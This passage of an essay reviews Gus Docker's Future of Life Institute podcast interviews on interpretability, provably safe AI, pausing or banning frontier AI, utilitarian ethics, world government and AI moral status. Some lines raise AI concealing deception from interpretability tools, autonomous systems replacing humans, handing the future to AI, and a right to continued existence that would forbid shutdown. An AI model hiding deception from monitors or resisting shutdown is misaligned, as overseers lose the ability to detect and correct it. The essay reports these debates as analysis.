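- Will AI models resist interpretation? If developers train a model until their tools stop finding deception, it may simply have learned to hide it.
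- Is it fast enough? This took more than ten minutes. Networks are enormous, and companies keep replacing them with bigger ones.

Nanda later became head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team and grew less ambitious. *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he sees no realistic way to get the robust guarantees some people want. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to probes, simple detectors trained to recognise one thing, such as a harmful request, from a network's internal activity. He wants a portfolio of such methods, each adding some confidence.

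Steve Omohundro does want guarantees. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (6 October 2023), he discussed a paper he wrote with FLI's president, Max Tegmark. In the paper's approach, engineers state exactly what a system must never do. An AI then writes a program and a proof that the program obeys those rules. A small checker verifies each step of the proof, and tamper-proof hardware won't run a program whose proof fails. Finding a proof can be very hard but checking one is easy, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because an AI that can't prove one program safe can write another.

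One topic was whether AI could find the proofs. AlphaProof did so for Olympiad problems the following summer, and the harder part now looks like deciding what to prove. A proof can show that a program never sends a certain command to a valve, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "harm no one". The proof also applies only to a description of the world, which may leave out whatever goes wrong. The chapters on formalising safety, digital replicas, guarantees and real-world safety discuss these problems for about 14 minutes of an interview that lasts more than an hour and a half. Another short chapter covers totalitarianism, an obvious danger if someone gets to decide which programs the world's chips will run.

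Docker told Elmore in February 2024 that he hoped to interview David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, because he wasn't sure he fully understood Dalrymple's model. The interview came out on 9 January 2025. Dalrymple's version of guaranteed-safe AI adds an explicit mathematical model of the part of the world where the AI will act. The checker allows an action only if there is a proof that, according to the model, the chance of harm stays below a set limit. This could work for a power grid, which engineers already simulate, but it is much harder to imagine for an AI that advises millions of people.

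### Holly Elmore's pause

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which organises protests outside AI companies. In *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, released on 29 February 2024, she called for an indefinite global pause on training frontier models, which she defined as those costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Safety research and less powerful AI could continue. She thought companies should have to prove their products are safe, so campaigners didn't owe them a list of conditions for restarting.

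Docker said the most common objection to a pause was the hardware overhang. Under this argument, chips, data and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so companies could leap ahead the moment it ended. Elmore replied that this assumes nothing else changes. She said data centres are the main buyers of these chips, and manufacturers wouldn't make as many if nobody could train large models. She also cited a study by the research group AI Impacts that looked for overhangs in other technologies and found hardly any. Docker suggested that gamers and cryptocurrency miners would still buy chips, but Elmore doubted they would buy enough.

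He then asked about algorithms, which people might keep improving anyway because they are useful for so many things. This is the stronger form of the objection, because if better algorithms halved the computation needed each year, the same chips could do 32 times as much after five years. Elmore said she was no expert and didn't have an answer. But she accepted part of the objection and argued that it was a reason to pause early, because a pause that starts just short of the danger leaves no room for such gains.

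Elmore rejected what some researchers call a surgical pause, in which companies continue until tests show that a model is dangerous, for the same reason. Docker presented the case for it, saying that safety researchers say they need the most advanced models to learn anything useful, and that MIRI itself was disappointed with the theoretical work it did before such models existed. Elmore said you don't clear a minefield by stepping forward to see what happens, and she wondered why anyone needed the largest models when they didn't yet understand the smallest ones. She also asked what a company would do differently after a model failed its tests, and Docker agreed that nobody knew.

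Elmore wanted enforcement to work something like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, with more monitoring. Docker brought up limits on computing power, and she thought them practical because advanced chips come through basically one supply chain. He objected that people can already download open models and improve them at home, which no chip limit would prevent. Elmore called this a defeated mentality and pointed out that cybersecurity works reasonably well, but she didn't explain how anyone would police what people do at home. Docker also worried that regulators might fail to tell safety research from work on capabilities and end up blocking both. She said that in that case it might be right to do neither until someone can tell them apart.

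Docker asked about China late in the conversation. "I think we should pause either way," Elmore said. She thought China might want the technology less than Americans assume, since its government has to stop chatbots from contradicting the Communist Party. She added that if your neighbour is building a bomb that could blow up, it makes no sense to build one too. Docker asked what would follow if an American company were more likely to build an aligned superintelligence, and could then prevent China from building another. Elmore said that justifications like this had got the world into its present position. That doesn't answer his question, because the bomb comparison only works if the American system would be about as likely to go wrong, and Docker was asking about a case where it wouldn't be. Soares has a more direct reply, because he thinks nobody can control a superintelligence with current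 methods, whichever country builds it. Docker didn't press Elmore, and moved on to how societies should decide which risks to take.

### Andrea Miotti's ban

Andrea Miotti, who founded the nonprofit Control AI, came on in October 2024 to discuss "A Narrow Path", a plan for reaching transformative AI safely. *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2024) has chapters on the benefits of narrow AI, the case against AI that improves itself, global coordination, and monitoring training runs, with ten minutes on each of the last two. He returned on 20 February 2026 for *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence* (Future of Life Institute), where he called for a worldwide ban on systems that can outsmart and overpower humans.

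Such a ban is harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Inspectors can count chips before training starts, but they can't test whether a system can overpower people until someone has built it. Monitoring training runs and forbidding self-improvement would stop developers before that point. But Docker's question about algorithms would matter more the longer a ban lasted, because a company or government that wanted to cheat would need fewer chips every year, so the permitted amount would have to keep falling.

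Miotti compares AI with tobacco, another industry that lobbied against regulation. The comparison is less helpful for race dynamics between countries, which he and Docker discuss. Restricting smoking saves lives at home whatever neighbouring countries do, but a country that gives up superintelligence on its own is still at risk if another country builds it.

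## What does Docker himself think, and how does he question his own employer?

Docker often argues a position only to test a guest, so his questions are a poor guide to his opinions. He gave his own views as a guest on the podcast Existential Hope. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit interested in emerging technologies, makes the podcast to collect hopeful scenarios for the future. Docker's 47-minute episode, *Beyond Survival*, came out on 26 January 2024.

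According to the Foresight Institute's summary, Docker is excited about the future despite the existential risk from AI. He finds the far future hard to picture and compares the gap in technology to the one between the Stone Age and today. Stone Age people could hardly have wished for antibiotics or telephones, and people now may be no better at guessing what their descendants will value. He looks forward to technologies that would give people more kinds of experience and let them explore consciousness. He also expects mental health to improve greatly, with people easily managing their state of mind and becoming happier and more productive.

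The programme exists to collect hopeful visions, so we can't tell from the interview how likely Docker thinks a good future is. But his hopes fit the ethics he defended earlier, in which the only thing that matters in itself is how life feels.

### His utilitarianism

Docker explained his ethics to Neil Sinhababu and Bryan Caplan on the Utilitarian Podcast before he worked for FLI, so he may have changed his mind since.

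Docker told Sinhababu that pleasure is objectively good in itself and pain is objectively bad in itself. His argument, adapted from Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, is that we learn what badness is by feeling pain, so "pain" and "intrinsic badness" are two concepts that refer to the same thing. On this view, all other moral ideas, such as a virtuous person or a just institution, have to be built up from this one.

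He said an action is wrong if it "will not maximize the balance of pleasure over pain" in the remaining lifetime of the universe. He admitted that this is incredibly difficult to know. His example was murder, which is wrong because it causes much more pain than pleasure. This test is looser than his definition. Buying a friend a present may cause only pleasure, but is wrong by his definition if the money would have done more good elsewhere.

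Sinhababu agreed with Docker about the value of pleasure but not about the concepts. He argued that if "bad" simply means painful, people who reject utilitarianism are misusing the word, and it would be odd for nobody to have noticed for thousands of years. He preferred a comparison with water, since alchemists understood the word but it took experiments to discover that water is H2O. Docker was unsure which of them was right. He thought people had missed the truth because they easily project the goodness of an experience onto something else. For example, a worshipper might credit a religious figure with goodness when "it is actually my pleasure that's good".

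Caplan pushed back harder when Docker interviewed him on the Utilitarian Podcast. He accepted that pain hurts and is usually bad, but saw no reason to think it was the only bad thing in the universe. As a counterexample, he said he would welcome Hitler's suffering even if nobody ever found out about it. Docker replied that he doesn't test moral theories against intuitions about imagined cases, because the experience of suffering as bad is more certain than complex moral reasoning. When he then asked Caplan to imagine Hitler's pain in isolation, with no effects on anyone else, Caplan pointed out that this was also a thought experiment.

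Docker said he would be less confident in utilitarianism if a prediction market forecast that people in a hundred years would disagree with it. He then limited this to a future in which humanity had become better informed and more rational. This is a strange exception to his distrust of intuitions, since those future people will presumably base their moral views partly on the same kind of intuitions.

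Caplan also argued that even the most conscientious utilitarians don't give away all their spare money, which suggests that they don't really find the theory convincing. Docker compared this to rejecting a theory of the universe because exploring all the stars would take too long. He said that suffering is bad even if we find it too demanding to do something about it. He added that trying to maximise happiness at every moment might backfire, so taking some time off could do more good.

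He was more modest about his hope of turning morality into a science that would draw on every discipline and help set research priorities. He called this a "mistaken youthful ambition", though he still liked the idea. He also said effective altruists should make avoiding dogmatism a main focus, because shared values can strongly motivate people even when those values are wrong.

### World government

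Docker told Sinhababu that the main extinction risks are now man-made, such as engineered pandemics, AI and nuclear war. He reasoned that humanity has survived natural dangers for about 200,000 years. If nature had a one in 10,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the chance of lasting that long would be about two in a billion, so the real risk is probably much lower. The same argument can't be made about a technology that is only a few years old.

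Docker put the case for a world government to Caplan as a challenge to libertarianism. He argued that protection from these risks is a public good, which means everyone benefits whether or not they help pay for it, so individual countries will provide too little. Caplan thought it would take a third world war to set up such a government. He also worried that a tyrannical world state might last for thousands of years. Dictatorships today have to compete with other countries, and their citizens can compare their lives with those of people elsewhere or escape, but a single world state would face no such pressure.

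When Sinhababu defended world government, Docker switched sides and raised worries much like Caplan's. He asked what would keep a world government in check once every country had given up its nuclear weapons, and where people could go if they disliked its policies. He then described a scenario in which an agency checks everyone's messages for the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. The agency has to keep finding risks to stay funded, so it keeps widening its definition of a risk. With help from AI, it becomes a secret police force that leaders use against their critics. Docker said he didn't know how credible this scenario was.

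Sinhababu answered that voters with a secret ballot could remove a government that spied on them, and that several bodies could check each other's use of surveillance. But he had no solution for an agency that spied on people secretly. Docker's last objection was that a single government couldn't try out different systems and learn which works best. Sinhababu would leave most matters to local governments, which could still experiment. He thought moving slowly was justified in preventing the end of the world, since there might be no second chance.

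Docker agreed that a liberal and democratic world government would be an improvement for billions of people. He said he was "genuinely undecided" on the trade-off between centralised and decentralised power.

He said much less about AI itself. Caplan dismissed AI risk as one of many fanciful scenarios that excite people and hardly ever happen, though he said a prediction market showing a 10% chance of very serious AI risk would change his mind a lot. Docker thought crowdsourced estimates of such disasters would be very valuable. He didn't give his own probability of disaster, a date for advanced AI or an opinion on how to align it in either conversation. His remarks at FLI don't settle these questions either. He told Ajeya Cotra that 2050 seemed very close, and agreed with Holly Elmore that nobody knew what a company would do after a model failed its safety tests.

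### Could an AI matter morally?

If pleasure and pain are all that matter, an AI's moral status depends on whether it can feel them, not on how intelligent it is. Docker didn't draw this conclusion himself, since he wasn't discussing AI when he defended the theory. But he suggested to Sinhababu that a fully scientific ethics has to treat conscious experiences as physical states or brain states. If that is right, whether a machine is conscious depends on what happens inside it, though it could still turn out that only living brains can produce feelings.

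Docker's interview with Joe Carlsmith for the Future of Life Institute includes about nine minutes on whether we can understand AI sentience and another three on telling real sentience from fake. The second problem is especially hard with language models. They learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, so a model could describe pain convincingly without feeling any.

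Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, was Docker's guest on 16 May 2025. Sebo argues that we should give a being's interests some weight if there is a realistic chance that it is conscious, just as a small chance of hitting someone is enough reason not to drive drunk. This could matter a great deal for AI because software is easy to copy. If a billion copies of a system each had a 1% chance of being able to suffer, the expected number able to suffer would be ten million. The expected number would be the same if the copies were identical, with a 1% chance that all of them could suffer and a 99% chance that none could.

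A critic can reply that this gives small probabilities too much weight. Companies could create vast numbers of systems that almost certainly feel nothing, and protecting them would take resources from people and animals that certainly do feel. But a utilitarian like Docker can't easily avoid the calculation, because his definition of a wrong action covers pleasure and pain wherever they occur. His choice of guest shows that he thinks the question is worth an episode, but it doesn't show which answer he favours.

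Dan Faggella asks a more radical question, whether people should eventually hand the future over to AI. His "worthy successor" would be an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we should be glad to let it decide what happens next. He appeared on the podcast on 3 May 2024, and the episode's description on Play Podcasts lists topics including whether humanity should eventually create AGI and how AI will change the balance of power between institutions.

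Humans have no special claim to the future under the theory Docker defended. If a successor would experience far more happiness than humanity ever could, strictly speaking it should take over. The obvious danger is that people could wrongly believe the successor is conscious. A civilisation of brilliant machines that feel nothing would be worthless on this theory, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake. A utilitarian can therefore reject Faggella's proposal in practice for a very long time without objecting to it in principle. Someone who thinks humanity should keep control whatever the successor is like needs a different argument.

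### When FLI's leaders are the guests

FLI has taken sides on many of the questions Docker discusses. Filan (2025), host of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, mentions FLI's open letter calling for a pause and its work on improving the EU's AI Act. According to the show's description on Play Podcasts, FLI also lobbies the United Nations and the US government. Its recent projects include a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" and an index of AI safety. Because FLI employs Docker, his interviews with its leaders are a good test of his independence.

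Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), discussed an essay in the episode *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)*, released on 13 March 2025. He argues that AI companies may succeed in building AGI within years, and that autonomous, general-purpose systems smarter than people will almost inevitably replace humans. He would instead build "Tool AI", which people direct and use for particular purposes. A program that predicts the shape of proteins would qualify, but one that could run the whole laboratory by itself would not. Under his proposal, governments would coordinate a slowdown and monitor large training runs.

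Two chapters in the interview cover serious objections to the plan, at about ten minutes each. The first is about whether reasoning models undermine compute governance, the control of AI through the chips it needs. These models give better answers when they calculate for longer after training, so a government that watches only training runs could miss much of what makes a system capable. It would also have to watch how people run the system. Docker had raised a similar problem with Elmore a year earlier, when he asked whether better algorithms would let companies get around a pause.

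The second chapter is about why alignment isn't enough. Even if engineers could align AGI, there might still be reason to give it up, because an obedient AGI could replace most workers and give enormous power to whoever controlled it. These are good questions to put to an employer, but the headings don't show who raised them or how hard Docker pressed.

Docker had worried that an agency monitoring dangerous technology could become a secret police. Aguirre's plan needs an agency to monitor training runs, but neither of Aguirre's interviews has a chapter on how the monitors might abuse their position. Steve Omohundro's interview had a chapter on totalitarianism, and Liron Shapira's had one on the risks of centralising power. Docker may have asked Aguirre about abuse during the chapters on monitoring and international coordination.

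The notes for the 2025 episode are also less neutral than usual. They begin with "I interview Anthony Aguirre" and then present his thesis as fact, including the claim that AI companies "are likely to succeed soon", while the notes for Faggella and Shapira list what each guest came to discuss. FLI was promoting its own essay, and a listener who read only the notes could easily miss that its claims are controversial.

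Aguirre's second interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026), came out on 11 May. This time the notes attribute the argument to him. He describes four races between AI companies: to capture people's attention, to win their emotional attachment, to automate their work and to build superintelligence. He thinks these races concentrate power and reduce people's control over their own lives. According to the Future of Life Institute, his remedies are legal liability, limits on access, guardrails outside the AI system itself, international cooperation and tools that stay under meaningful human control.

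Deciding what counts as a tool is hard. Many customers want an AI agent that can finish a long task without supervision, and each extra step it takes alone makes human control a little less meaningful. The interview has seven minutes on defining "pro-human" AI and another seven on agents and accountability. Four chapter titles in the 2025 interview were questions, but none are in this one. This is weak evidence that Docker had become gentler, because the change may reflect the production company that now makes the show more than it reflects him.

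FLI's leaders appeared more often in autumn 2026. The Future of Life Institute's website lists seven episodes from 6 October to 2 December, and three of the guests, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Max Tegmark and Aguirre, are co-founders of FLI. Tegmark's episode, *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*, came out on 13 November. FLI named no interviewer for that episode or for Aguirre's on 2 December, so neither can be used to judge Docker. The title of Aguirre's episode, "Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever", shows that the feed has carried a case against AI rights as well as Sebo's case for taking AI interests seriously. The two positions conflict most directly over shutdown, because a right to continued existence would forbid switching off a dangerous system, which is a basic safety measure.

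Docker has also given plenty of time to people who disagree with FLI, which suggests that the institute doesn't want only guests who agree with it. Robin Hanson told him that most work on AI safety was premature, and Faggella wants humanity to consider giving up the control that Aguirre wants to protect.

The praise for Docker's interviewing comes from people with a reason to be kind. The Future of Life Institute, his employer, credits him with "thoughtful curiosity" on the podcast's home page. Caplan called his question about world government "deep and wonderful", then explained why he thought world government was a terrible idea.
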